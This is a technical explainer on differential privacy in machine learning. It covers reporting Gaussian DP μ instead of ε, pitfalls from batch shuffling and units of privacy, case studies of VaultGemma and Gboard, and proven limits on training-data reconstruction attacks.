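Developers usually choose δ according to the size of the dataset, so papers often report ε at different values of δ. Comparing these epsilons directly can rank the algorithms in the wrong order. In an example from Kulynych, one algorithm with Gaussian noise has ε = 6 at δ = 1e-5, and another has ε = 8 at δ = 1e-9. The second is slightly more private at every false positive rate, despite its larger ε, because its μ is 1.26 and the first algorithm's is 1.31.

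The order can change because the same algorithm has a larger ε at a smaller δ. An algorithm with μ = 1 has ε = 4.4 at δ = 1e-5 and 5.8 at δ = 1e-8, according to *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*. If the second algorithm in Kulynych's example had been reported at δ = 1e-5, its ε would have been about 5.7, which is comparable with the first algorithm's 6.

The same ε can also require different amounts of noise, depending on δ. An ε of 1 corresponds to a μ of 0.27 at δ = 1e-5 but only 0.18 at δ = 1e-9. To reach ε = 1 at the smaller δ, a developer has to add about one and a half times as much noise to a count.

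A reader who doesn't know that both algorithms use Gaussian noise can't rank the pairs (6, 1e-5) and (8, 1e-9). The second permits more correct accusations at most false positive rates, but the first permits more at rates below about 4 in a billion because its δ is larger.

### Fitting a safe μ to a real run

Gomez and colleagues propose that developers report μ as the main description of their privacy guarantee. They calculate it without the central limit formula, in three steps:

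1. A numerical accountant calculates the run's trade-off curve as a list of points (αᵢ, βᵢ) joined by straight lines, where αᵢ is a false positive rate and βᵢ the matching false negative rate.
2. For each point, a program finds the μ whose curve passes through it, which is Φ⁻¹(1 − αᵢ) − Φ⁻¹(βᵢ).
3. The developer reports the largest of these values.

The GDP curve for the largest μ lies on or below every point and, because it's convex, on or below the lines between them. The run is therefore at least as private as the reported μ implies, whatever the number of steps, and no smaller μ would be valid. Once the accountant has finished, the fitting takes microseconds.

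A valid μ could still make the run look much less private than it is. Gomez and colleagues measure this gap with *regret*, the smallest amount by which the run's exact curve must be shifted both down and to the left so that it no longer lies above the reported curve anywhere. Regret is also the most by which the reported curve can understate an attacker's chance of guessing wrongly, over all possible starting beliefs. If regret is below 0.01, the reported μ overstates the attacker's highest accuracy by at most one percentage point when members and non-members are equally common. Gomez and colleagues consider that good enough to treat μ as a complete description. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) uses the same measure in its version of the central limit theorem, which says that the distance between the combined curve and some GDP curve shrinks to zero as steps are added.

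Their main example is De and colleagues' 40-layer network, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and δ = 1e-5. Training took 2,000 steps with σ = 9.4, and each batch contained about a third of the 50,000 images. The fitted μ is 1.57. Regret is expressed here as a percentage:

| Description of the run | Regret |
|---|---|
| μ | 0.10% |
| One (ε, δ) pair | 21.7% |
| zCDP (one number, ρ) | 21.8% |
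| Rényi budgets at all orders | 20.8% |

At a false positive rate of 10%, the fitted μ limits the true positive rate to 61%. Gomez and colleagues put the limit at 99.95% from the pair alone (the formula gives 99.97%), which is almost no protection. The full set of Rényi budgets takes much more space to report than μ, yet it describes this run about as badly as the pair. For comparison, describing Laplace noise by its ε, the traditional choice, has a regret of 3.4%.

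The fitted value of 1.57 is lower than the 1.67 that corresponds to ε = 8. By the exact formula, μ = 1.57 gives an ε of about 7.45 at δ = 1e-5, so the run was slightly more private than its reported ε implies. A privacy accounting method that somewhat overestimates ε would explain the difference.

One table in the paper restates the results of De and colleagues with μ in place of ε, and it incorrectly pairs ε = 1 with μ = 0.21. The exact formula and the paper's own conversion table both give μ = 0.27 for ε = 1 at δ = 1e-5. The central limit formula gives about 0.25 for the settings De and colleagues used for that run (906 steps, σ = 40 and batches of 16,384).

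The method also works outside machine learning. The Census Bureau protected the published tables of the 2020 US census with TopDown, a system that adds noise to a large number of counts. Gomez and colleagues find that μ = 2.70 describes its guarantee closely. Their analysis takes a few seconds on a laptop, while an earlier one took more than nine hours on 96 virtual processors. Because μ doesn't depend on a choice of δ, a reader can compare the census's 2.70 directly with the image classifier's 1.57. The highest accuracy a membership attack can reach is 91% for the census and 78% for the classifier.

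### Is GDP only an approximation?

The definition of GDP applies to runs with a finite number of steps. A run with 2,000 steps is μ-GDP if its trade-off curve never falls below the curve for μ, and a numerical accountant can check this directly. A common objection is that GDP holds only for an infinite number of steps, which Gomez and colleagues call a misconception. The misconception is understandable because the early papers on GDP in deep learning relied on the central limit formula, which is only one way to estimate μ and can overstate the protection.

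Reporting μ with its regret takes two numbers, just like ε and δ, and others have objected to this. But a reader can compare two values of μ without knowing the regret, because each is a valid guarantee by itself. A high regret means only that the run is more private than μ suggests; regret isn't a probability of failure.

Developers who use DP-SGD have little reason not to report μ. They need to run the accountant anyway, and a reader who prefers ε can calculate it from μ for any δ. It's also useful to publish σ, q and T so that others can check the calculation.

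### When μ is a poor description

Gomez and colleagues tried many combinations of DP-SGD settings and found that μ fit better with more noise and more steps. The effect of the sampling rate was less regular. As a rule of thumb, they expect regret below 0.01 if σ is at least 2 and the run has at least 400 steps. The running example easily meets both conditions, but the million-record example has σ = 1, so a developer with such settings should calculate the regret before treating μ as a complete summary of the privacy guarantee.

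Randomised response is a poor match for GDP even though its guarantee is simple. Any algorithm that satisfies ε with δ = 0 is also μ-GDP with

μ = −2Φ⁻¹(1/(e^ε + 1))

For ε = 1 this gives μ = 1.23, more than four times the μ = 0.27 of a Gaussian run with ε = 1 at δ = 1e-5. It has to be this large because randomised response lets an attacker reach 73.1% accuracy. But ε is the better number to report for randomised response, because at a false positive rate of 1%, μ = 1.23 would allow a true positive rate of 13.7%, while the real limit is 2.7%.

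An algorithm that can fail outright has no finite μ. If it publishes a record with probability 1e-5, an attacker can identify 1 in 100,000 members without accusing a non-member. In the game with two bell curves, an attacker who never makes a false accusation can't make a correct one either, however far apart the centres are. A developer can therefore convert (1, 1e-5) to μ = 0.27 only if they also know that the algorithm behaves like Gaussian noise.

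Researchers don't yet know the trade-off curve for some other methods. PATE, for example, trains many models on separate parts of the private data and lets them vote on the label of each new example. It then adds noise to the vote counts and publishes only the winning label. This last step is a form of *report noisy max*, for which nobody has found a general formula for the curve. Methods that adjust the noise to the dataset, such as smooth sensitivity, have the same problem. Gomez and colleagues advise developers who use such methods, or whose μ has a high regret, to publish the tightest guarantee they can prove along with the usual ε and δ. If developers can calculate the curve, this guarantee can be a table of its points.

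## What a reported epsilon leaves unsaid: whose data, which sampling, which steps

To interpret a reported ε or μ, a reader has to know what counts as a record, how the developer picked the batches, and which uses of the data the limit covers. These details can matter more than the number. The table changes one detail at a time in the running example, which has 50,000 records, batches of 500, 10,000 steps and σ = 3.8.

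| What changes | ε at δ = 1e-5 |
|---|---|
| Nothing: one record added or removed, independent draws for each batch | 1 |
| Neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record | about 2.15 |
| One person has five records | about 6.2 |
| The developer reshuffles the data before every pass | at least about 1.15 |
| The developer shuffles once and keeps the order | about 14 |
| The developer trains 20 networks and counts them all | about 5.4 |

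### Whose data a record holds

In *example-level* privacy, the unit of privacy is one training example, such as an image. In *sequence-level* privacy, it is a fixed-length stretch of text. *User-level* privacy covers everything one person contributed.

The difference matters when people contribute more than one record. Suppose the 50,000 records are hospital visits by 10,000 patients with five visits each. Removing a patient means removing five records, and applying the definition once for each of them gives

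P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e⁵ · P[A(D₅) ∈ S] + δ(1 + e + e² + e³ + e⁴)

where D₅ is the dataset without that patient. A guarantee of (1, 1e-5) for each visit therefore becomes ε = 5 and δ = 8.6e-4 for each patient. A simpler and looser formula, kδe^((k−1)ε) for k records, gives a δ of 2.7e-3. Both values of δ are well above 1 in 10,000, so neither is much of a guarantee for 10,000 patients.

If the run behaves like Gaussian noise, the guarantee weakens more slowly than under the general rule. Five records multiply μ by five, from 0.268 to 1.34, which corresponds to ε = 6.2 at δ = 1e-5. An attacker guessing whether a patient's five visits are in the data could then be right at most 75% of the time, compared with 99.3% under the general rule. For a single visit, the limit is 55%.

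A developer who wants ε = 1 for each patient can treat each patient as one record by sampling patients instead of visits, averaging each patient's gradients, and clipping that average to length C. With the same sampling rate, σ and number of steps, the guarantee is still (1, 1e-5), but per patient. However, a batch then contains only 100 patients, so the noise in the average gradient is five times as large. With a million parameters, the length of the noise rises from 7.6C to 38C.

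Even user-level privacy doesn't cover everything about a person, because other people's records can mention them. If someone's emails are removed from a dataset, the replies that quote them are still there.

### Removing a record or replacing it

Removing an example changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most C, but replacing it can change the sum by 2C, if the old and new gradients both have length C and point in opposite directions. In the full-batch version of the running example, defining ε by replacement instead of removal doubles μ to 0.536 and raises ε from 1 to about 2.15. Two papers could therefore report ε = 1 and ε = 2.15 for identical training.

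Many recent papers use *zero-out* neighbours, where a dummy record with a gradient of zero replaces a real one. The guarantee means the same as for adding or removing a record, but the dataset keeps its size, which allows analysis of fixed-size batches.

### Shuffled batches

The calculation behind ε = 1 assumes that the developer draws each record independently for every batch, so batch sizes vary. Most training code instead shuffles the data and cuts it into equal batches, because random access is slow when a dataset doesn't fit in memory and much software and hardware needs batches of a fixed size. Many developers have shuffled their data but reported the ε for independent draws. Abadi and colleagues described this mismatch in 2016.

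Fixed batch sizes are a problem because the other records can reveal which batch contains the target. If an attacker works out that a batch of 500 contains only 499 other records, the target must be in it; if it contains 500 others, the target isn't. The attacker can then concentrate on the batch that contains the target, so the target is no longer hidden among many batches. With independent draws, the other records reveal nothing about which batches contain the target.

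*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much ε can differ between independent draws and shuffled data for a single pass of 10,000 steps at δ = 1e-6. With σ = 0.5, ε is below 1.96 for independent draws but above 10.99 for shuffled data. A fixed order known to the attacker gives 11.00, so in the worst case shuffling has almost no benefit. With σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for independent draws and above 0.26 for shuffled data. The ratio is still large, though both values are small.

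When training makes several passes over the data, ε depends on whether the developer reshuffles between them. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) shows that E passes in a fixed order reveal as much as one Gaussian step with noise σ/√E. The running example has 100 passes, so σ = 3.8 shrinks to 0.38, and ε is about 14. Shuffling once and keeping that order doesn't help, because the paper's lower bound on ε for that case is also about 14. Reshuffling before every pass gives an ε of about 1.15 for the same worst-case data, according to a central limit approximation, although other data might be worse with reshuffling.

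In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), Annamalai, Balle and colleagues tested shuffled training with privacy audits, in which researchers attack a training procedure to measure a lower bound on its real ε. They trained a small network many times on 10,000 images of clothing, with enough noise for ε = 1 under independent draws. The measured ε was 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000, so the audit found a violation only with the smaller batches.

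They also audited the settings of 101 published training runs and found a substantial gap between reported and measured ε in two-thirds of them. The largest gap was for a language model with a reported ε of 3 and a measured ε of 12.73. Some of the settings came from De and colleagues, who shuffled their data but reported ε for independent draws. Their CIFAR-10 results probably need little correction, since the largest gap was between a reported ε of 6.24 and a measured ε of 6.39. For a dataset of photographs of places, the reported value was 7.53 and the measured value was 13.54.

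These audits assume an attacker who sees every noisy update and controls some or all of the other gradients. When the attacker could insert only the target's gradient, the measured ε stayed below the reported one in every setting tested. Shuffling may therefore weaken privacy only a little against realistic attackers. But a reported ε is supposed to hold against the strongest attacker, and for many of these runs it doesn't.

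### Better ways to form batches

Independent draws are practical even for very large datasets. *Scalable DP-SGD* describes *truncated Poisson sampling*, which pads small batches with dummy records and drops surplus records from the rare batches that exceed a maximum size. If the maximum is well above the expected size, this adds almost nothing to δ. In tests on about 46 million online advertising records, private training with independent draws worked about as well as with shuffling when the noise was the same.

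*Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method nearly as simple as shuffling. In each pass, the developer assigns every record independently to one random batch. Every record still appears exactly once per pass, but the batch sizes vary, so the other records don't reveal which batch contains the target. Accuracy was comparable to that of shuffling at the same noise, and in practical settings privacy was similar to or better than with independent draws.

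*Random allocation* generalises this method by using each record in a fixed number of randomly chosen steps. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* reports that, for Gaussian noise, the most accurate analysis shows slightly better privacy with random allocation than with independent draws in nearly all settings.

However, a developer who switches to random allocation can't always keep the old privacy accountant. With independent draws at q = 0.01, a record has a 37% chance of missing all 100 batches of one pass, so no output can reduce the odds that it was in the dataset to less than 37% of their starting value. Random allocation uses every record, so an output can be stronger evidence that a record is absent.

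Che and Xu (2026) show in *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* that Rényi budgets for independent draws still limit the evidence that a record was present, if the accountant uses only whole-number orders of 2 or more. An accountant that tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss needs formulas for the new scheme. Researchers still have no tight accounting method for ordinary shuffling.

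### Errors in the code

Small changes to the code can also invalidate a guarantee. Some programs save time with *microbatching*, which averages the gradients of several examples before clipping. Removing one example can then turn a clipped average of length C into one that points the opposite way, a change of 2C. The real μ is then up to twice the reported one, as it is when an example is replaced instead of removed. TensorFlow's documentation now marks *tf_privacy.compute_dp_sgd_privacy*, a function for calculating ε, as deprecated because it ignores this doubling and assumes independent draws.

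Incomplete shuffling is another risk. Common data-loading tools shuffle within a buffer, so if the dataset is larger than the buffer, a record tends to stay near its original position. Other code forms the batches first and then shuffles only their order. Annamalai and colleagues found one or the other in 2.6% of public repositories for non-private training. When they audited both at a theoretical ε of 0.1, they measured an ε of 0.29 for shuffling within a buffer and 1.00 for shuffling whole batches. A developer who adds clipping and noise to existing training code could easily inherit such a flaw.

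### Trial runs

The ε from an accountant normally covers one training run, but developers often try many settings on the private data and keep the best network. If a developer trains 20 networks at ε = 1 each, the Gaussian guarantees combine to give μ = 0.268 × √20 = 1.2, or an ε of about 5.4. Keeping the total ε at 1 would require a σ of about 17 in every run.

This calculation treats all 20 networks as published. Publishing only the best one can still reveal a lot, through the choice itself. Suppose each run gets either a good or a bad score, and one record raises the chance of a bad score from 27% to 73%, the most that ε = 1 permits when δ is zero. The chance that all 20 runs score badly then rises from about 1 in 250 billion to 1 in 530. Anyone who sees that the best network has a bad score can be almost certain that the record was in the training data. Gaussian noise limits the privacy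 loss to the ε of 5.4 above, which is still far from 1.

Nicolas Papernot and Thomas Steinke analysed a safer procedure in 2021. The developer draws the number of runs at random, keeps it secret, and publishes only the best network. If a single run satisfies ε with δ = 0, the whole search satisfies between two and three times that ε, depending on how the developer draws the number. This multiple doesn't grow with the average number of runs. Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar had already proved the factor of three for one way of drawing the number. Papernot and Steinke extended the analysis to Rényi differential privacy, so it can be used for DP-SGD.

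### Public data that may be sensitive

When a developer pretrains on public data, ε covers only the private records used afterwards. For the network that reached 94.7% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, the guarantee does not cover the ImageNet photographs used in pretraining. Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini criticised this practice in 2022. They argued that data on the public web can still be sensitive, and that people may wrongly assume a model described as private protects all of its training data. Cyffers gives the example of contact details published in a patent. Their owner may object if a language model reproduces them in a different context, such as targeted advertising.

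The critics also doubt that the usual benchmarks show how well private training works. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 share many kinds of objects, so a network may learn most of the "private" task during pretraining. Cyffers regards this as a way to game both accuracy and ε, and argues that if private data also appears in the public dataset, the privacy budget should include it. Mokhtari and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet barely helped with chest X-rays at ε = 1, which fits this criticism. Another concern is that pretraining favours models too large to run on people's own devices, so users have to send their data to a company.

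The guarantee still holds for the private records after public pretraining, provided that those records aren't also in the public data. A hospital that adapts a public model with DP-SGD limits what the model reveals about its patients. Arun Ganesh and colleagues argued in 2023 that pretraining helps for reasons other than overlap between the public and private data. In their view, noisy training is bad at finding a promising region of possible networks but reasonably good at improving a network already in one. The gains that Tang and colleagues got from artificial images support Ganesh's argument, because those images show no real objects.

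These replies are better reasons for using the method than for calling it "private". That label is accurate for the hospital's patients but misleading for people whose data was in the pretraining set. Training privately from the start avoids the problem but reduces accuracy much more.

### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1e-10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens in the training of a language model with one billion parameters. It also gives the noise multiplier σ, the number of steps, the expected batch size, the neighbour relation and the accountant. Training used truncated Poisson sampling, which matters because σ was only 0.61. With so little noise, reporting the same ε for shuffled data could have been badly wrong.

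The unit of privacy, a sequence, is harder to interpret because Google packed short documents together and split long ones, so a sequence can contain several documents or part of one. Google also included some documents up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate units. If someone's address appears in seven sequences, the general rule for group privacy gives ε = 14 at a δ of about 2e-5. At 13 sequences, δ exceeds 1 and the rule gives no guarantee. Accounting with the full privacy curve could give a stronger guarantee, but someone quoted in hundreds of documents would probably still have no useful one.

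When information about a person appears in many training sequences, a model trained with sequence-level privacy may still learn facts about them that it would not have learned from any single sequence. The guarantee permits this because removing any one sequence would make little difference. That may be fine for the career of a head of state, but not for the name of a crime victim that many newspapers printed.

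The δ is also rather large for the dataset. Thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences of this length, so 1/N is about 8e-11, slightly below the reported δ. The ε also seems to cover only the final run. Google used many other training runs to help choose the settings, and those runs would add to the privacy loss if they used the same data.

To test VaultGemma for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples of its training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. They found no exact copies and no near copies (at most 10% of the text changed). Every non-private Gemma model they tested had memorised some text. The results are good evidence that VaultGemma rarely copies its training data, but the test would miss a fact that the model learned from many differently worded documents.

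### Gboard

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android, uses small language models to correct and predict words. Google trains these models on data from people's phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new training system, which Google announced in October 2026.

The unit of privacy is in effect one device. The analysis limits the number of training rounds any device can take part in and counts its contributions together. A phrase someone often types on one phone is therefore protected much better than under sequence-level privacy. A person who uses a phone and a tablet would count as two units.

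Daly and colleagues report the budget as ρ, the single parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy. For the English model, ρ fell from 0.641 to 0.215. If the guarantee is Gaussian, as the noise suggests, μ equals √(2ρ) and fell from 1.13 to 0.66. At δ = 1e-8, ε then fell from about 6.6 to 3.6. The highest possible accuracy of a membership guess fell from 71% to 63%. In a test with 3.5 million devices in each group, typing speed and the share of words that users modified stayed about the same.

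Much of the improvement came from better scheduling. The old system had to use devices whenever they were charging and connected to Wi-Fi. Within 5,000 rounds, one device could take part eight times, at intervals as short as 561 rounds. The new system first collects encrypted data from millions of devices and then trains on Google's servers, so it can spread the contributions evenly. Each device takes part at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. Fewer, more widely spaced contributions have less combined effect on the output, so the noise multiplier could fall from 9.54 to 5.16 for a ρ of 0.232.

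Outsiders couldn't check what Google's servers did in the old system. The new one trains inside *trusted execution environments*, which are protected parts of a computer that hide data from its operator and can prove which program they are running. The check works as follows:

1. Google publishes the training program in a public log, along with digital fingerprints of the software that runs it.
2. Before uploading anything, a phone checks that the log contains the rules for processing its data. It then encrypts the data and ties it to those rules.
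3. A key server, which also runs in a protected environment, releases the decryption key only to software with the right fingerprints.
4. Anyone can read the program to see how it adds noise, and can rebuild the software from its source code to confirm the fingerprints.

After a crash, the system allows training to restart only from a point after the last published result. If training restarted from an earlier round, it could publish a second result for the same data with fresh noise, and an attacker could average the two.

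Some trust is still necessary. Protected environments have known weaknesses, and an operator may infer some data from side effects of the computation. Google can also load non-public settings while the program runs, although auditors can see how the program uses them. Daly and colleagues claim no privacy benefit from random sampling because Google can see which encrypted uploads each round uses. Still, an outsider can check far more than with VaultGemma, where nobody can confirm from the published weights that Google added the noise.

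### A complete privacy statement

TensorFlow now recommends a function that produces a written statement instead of a bare ε. For the running example, with hospital visits as records, a complete statement would include the following:

- The guarantee is ε = 1 at δ = 1e-5, or μ = 0.27, for adding or removing one visit. A patient has at most five visits, which gives an ε of about 6.2 at the same δ.
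- Training took 10,000 steps with σ = 3.8. The code drew each visit independently with probability 0.01 for every batch and clipped each visit's gradient separately. The statement also names the accountant and its version.
- The guarantee covers one training run. The developer chose all settings on public data, or else the statement gives the total ε including the trial runs.
- The guarantee doesn't cover the data used for pretraining. The statement names that data and describes any known overlap with the private records.
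- The developer publishes the final weights and nothing else computed from the visits, such as accuracy figures for individual hospitals.
- The training code is public, and the statement explains how an outsider can check that the developer actually ran it.

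## Proven limits on reconstructing a training record

A differential privacy guarantee limits how well anyone can tell whether a hospital visit was in the training data, but patients may care more about what the record of the visit contains. On a social network, membership is often public, and the harm comes from recovering a member's private photos.

Reconstruction is harder than membership inference because the attacker has to pick one answer out of many, as in the emoji survey. Suppose a training photo shows a car whose number plate ends in four unknown digits. There are 10,000 possibilities, so identifying the right one takes about 13 bits of information, while answering a membership question takes only one. A model can therefore leak enough information to reveal that the photo was in the training data without leaking enough to identify the plate.

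Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) point out in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* that an ε small enough to prevent membership inference also prevents accurate reconstruction. An attacker who can reconstruct records accurately can also tell which of two candidates a developer trained on, by reconstructing the record and choosing the closer candidate. It is less obvious how much protection against reconstruction remains when ε is too large to hide membership.

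### The attacker with one record missing

Balle and colleagues study the attacker implied by the definition of differential privacy, who knows the training algorithm, the finished weights and every record except one. Without differential privacy, this attacker can sometimes recover the missing record exactly. When a developer trains a linear or logistic regression to its optimum, the gradients of all the records and of any penalty term add up to zero. The attacker can calculate every other term in that sum and so find the missing record's gradient, which in these models reveals the record.

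Neural networks need a different method. The researchers trained thousands of networks on the known records plus one substitute for the missing record, using a different substitute each time. They then trained another network to reconstruct the substitute from the resulting weights. Given the real model's weights, this network produced recognisable images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Training on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images instead of 5,000 gave almost no protection. But the attack failed if the attacker didn't know the network's starting weights. It also failed against DP-SGD, even at large values of ε. At small values, the attack produced realistic pictures that looked nothing like the true digit.

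A better attack might still have succeeded, so Balle and colleagues also looked for a limit that holds for every attack.

### Reconstruction robustness

Their definition, *reconstruction robustness*, needs an error measure ℓ(z, ẑ), which compares the true record z with the attacker's guess ẑ, and a threshold r. A guess succeeds if its error is at most r. The definition also needs a probability distribution over possible records, which describes what the attacker believes before seeing the model. An algorithm A is (r, γ)-reconstruction robust if, for every set of known records D₋ and every attack R,

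P[ℓ(z, R(A(D₋ ∪ {z}))) ≤ r] ≤ γ

The probability is over the choice of z and the random draws during training. γ therefore limits the average success rate, and after an unusually revealing training run, the attacker's chance of success can exceed γ.

For the number plate, the error could be 0 if all four digits are right and 1 otherwise. For a whole photo, it could be the average squared difference between pixels. Balle and colleagues call the choice of error measure and threshold a policy question, because it should reflect how much leakage would seriously harm the person.

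The baseline success κ is the success rate of the best guess the attacker could make without the model:

κ = the largest value, over all guesses ẑ, of P[ℓ(z, ẑ) ≤ r]

If all four-digit combinations are equally likely, κ for the number plate is 1 in 10,000.

Suppose an attacker has narrowed the missing record down to two candidates and starts out 73.1% sure which one it is. If, for every pair of candidates and every set of known records, no attack does better than guessing the more likely candidate, the algorithm satisfies ε = 1 with δ = 0. Balle and colleagues prove the same result for every ε, using a starting belief of e^ε/(e^ε + 1). Protecting a record's contents against every possible attacker, including one this well informed, therefore requires full differential privacy. Weaker guarantees suffice only if the attacker is less certain.

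### From a privacy budget to a limit

If the developer trains without the target's record, the model contains no information about it, and every attack succeeds with probability at most κ. With δ = 0, adding the record can multiply that probability by at most e^ε, so

γ ≤ e^ε · κ

At ε = 1, the chance of correctly guessing the plate can rise from 1 in 10,000 to at most 2.7 in 10,000. If δ is above zero, the limit rises by δ.

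Balle and colleagues also give a version for Rényi differential privacy, which has a budget ε_α for each order α:

γ ≤ (κ · e^(ε_α))^((α − 1)/α)

For Gaussian noise, whose budget at order α is ρα, the best choice of order gives

γ ≤ e^(−(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)²)

provided that ρ is less than ln(1/κ). This last quantity measures how uncertain the attacker is at the start, and it can be very large for images. Suppose the attacker knows only that a record is a point somewhere in a ball with 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. A guess succeeds if it lies within half the ball's radius of the true point. The baseline is then 1 in 2^3072. Even with ε = 1,000 and δ = 0, an attack could succeed with probability of only about 1 in 10^490.

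That calculation helps explain why reconstruction attacks can fail at values of ε that give no useful protection against membership inference. But it assumes the attacker knows very little about the record beforehand, and real photos are much more predictable than random points in a ball.

### A limit calculated from DP-SGD itself

The limits above lose some precision by summarising a training run as a privacy budget. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, work directly with the probabilities of DP-SGD's possible outputs. An attack succeeds with probability at most κ when the record is left out of training. They calculate the highest probability that any event with this limit could have when the record is included, which gives an upper bound on the attack's success.

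In a membership attack, this is the highest true positive rate at a false positive rate of κ. So if f is the trade-off curve, which gives the lowest possible false negative rate at each false positive rate,

γ ≤ 1 − f(κ)

For DP-SGD with T steps, sampling rate q and noise multiplier σ, they estimate the limit by simulation:

1. Draw a million random outcomes as if the record were absent. Each outcome is a list of T normal draws with standard deviation σ.
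2. For each outcome, calculate how many times likelier it would be if the record were in the dataset and joined each batch with probability q.
3. Keep the fraction κ of outcomes with the highest ratios.
4. Add up those ratios and divide by a million.

For a run with a single step, this takes about 0.2 seconds on a laptop processor.

The table compares the limits for the full-batch version of the running example, which has ε = 1 at δ = 1e-5, μ = 0.268 and ρ = 0.036.

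| Baseline success | Limit from the pair (1, 1e-5) | Limit from ρ | Limit from the trade-off curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 81.6% | 66.1% | 60.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 27.2% | 17.1% | 15.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.72% | 2.18% | 1.98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0282% | 0.0305% | 0.0279% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0013% | 0.00039% | 0.00036% |

The trade-off curve gives the lowest limit in every row. For the number plate, the limit from the (ε, δ) pair is nearly as low, and the limit from ρ is slightly higher than both. At a baseline of 1 in a million, most of the pair's limit comes from δ.

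### An attack that comes close to the limit

To find out whether the limit could be much lower, Hayes and colleagues designed an attack for someone who has a list of candidates, one of which is the true record. This attacker sees the noisy gradients from every training step and knows all the other records. With full batches, the attack works as follows:

1. At each step, subtract the clipped gradients of the known records. This leaves the target's gradient plus noise.
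2. Calculate the clipped gradient that each candidate would have had at that step.
3. Multiply each candidate's gradient by the leftover, entry by entry, and add up the products. The total is the candidate's score for the step, and it tends to be high if the two vectors point the same way.
4. Add up each candidate's scores over all steps and name the candidate with the highest total.

If every gradient has length C, the true candidate's score averages C² at each step, while a candidate whose gradient is perpendicular to the true one averages zero. Noise gives both scores a standard deviation of σC². Over T steps, the true candidate's expected lead grows to √T/σ standard deviations, which is μ.

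In the full-batch version of the running example, that lead is only 0.268 standard deviations, so some other candidate usually comes out ahead by chance. With ten candidates whose gradients are all at right angles to each other, the attack would identify the correct one about 14.8% of the time. The limit is 15.5%, so no other attack could do much better.

With smaller batches, the target's gradient is missing from most steps, and those steps add only noise to the scores. The target takes part in about qT steps, so Hayes and colleagues improved the attack by keeping only each candidate's highest qT scores.

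### Ten candidates, a thousand candidates, or none

On CIFAR-10, the researchers took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained its last layer on 500 images for 100 full-batch steps. The attacker had ten candidate images, so guessing succeeds 10% of the time. The trade-off curve limits the attacker's success rate to 15.5% at ε = 1, about 76% at ε = 10, and practically 100% at ε = 100. The attack came close to the limit at all three values. The earlier limit of Balle and colleagues is nearly useless at ε = 10, where it allows a success rate of about 99%.

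Test accuracy was 61.9% at ε = 1, 89.1% at ε = 10 and 91.3% at ε = 100. At ε = 10, though, an attacker with a short list of candidates could identify the right image about three times out of four.

A longer list makes the attacker's task harder. With 1,024 candidates, the limit on the attacker's success rate is about 14% at ε = 10 and 0.23% at ε = 1. But with a longer list, access to the model can increase the attacker's success rate by a larger factor. At ε = 10, the 14% limit for 1,024 candidates is about 140 times the baseline, while the 76% limit for ten candidates is less than eight times the baseline. In tests on MNIST with up to 2,048 candidates, the attack stayed fairly close to the limit for ε below 10 and lists of up to 1,024. The gap widened for longer lists and larger ε, so the limit may be too pessimistic in those cases.

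The attack worked about equally well on networks with 8,000 and 800,000 parameters. When the attacker didn't know the other records, and so couldn't subtract their gradients, the attack was only somewhat weaker with four other records, but with 128 it did no better than guessing. The attack was also less successful when many gradients were shorter than the clipping norm. DP-SGD then adds more noise than is needed for those records, which the limit doesn't take into account.

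Hayes and colleagues also tested an attacker who has no list of candidates. This attacker starts from a random image and adjusts it until its gradients match the noisy ones. The attack began to work well at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10, whose images have about four times as many pixel values. An attacker who had only the final weights did far worse.

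These thresholds describe one attack by someone who knows nothing about what the photos might show, so they don't establish that an ε of 100 is safe for photos. At that ε, an attacker choosing among ten candidates would almost always pick the right one.

### The same epsilon with different risks

Hayes and colleagues also varied the sampling rate, adjusting σ to keep ε at 4 and δ at 1e-5. Training always took 100 steps, and the attacker again had ten candidates.

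| Sampling rate q | Limit on success | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 20% | about 15% |
| 0.99 | about 35% | about 32% |

The attack succeeded more than twice as often with q = 0.99 as with q = 0.01, although both runs satisfy (4, 1e-5)-differential privacy. The attack at q = 0.99 exceeded the limit for q = 0.01, so the difference in protection doesn't come from a loose bound.

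An (ε, δ) pair with such a small δ mostly describes rare, very revealing runs. With q = 0.01, a record joins one batch on average, and there is a 37% chance that it joins none, which leaves the attacker to guess. With q = 0.99, the record joins nearly every batch, so a typical run reveals more. The run with q = 0.01 uses less noise, so the record is more exposed when it does take part. The two runs can therefore have the same ε at δ = 1e-5 and still differ in how often an ordinary attack succeeds.

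In these experiments, a larger q or more steps generally raised the limit. A developer should therefore calculate the risk of reconstruction from σ, q and T, or from the whole trade-off curve. The running example also has q = 0.01, but it takes 10,000 steps and uses each record about 100 times. Its trade-off curve is close to that of Gaussian noise, so the figures for μ = 0.268 apply to it.

### One formula for several kinds of attack

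Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, prove that the same limit holds for any algorithm with a known trade-off curve:

success ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

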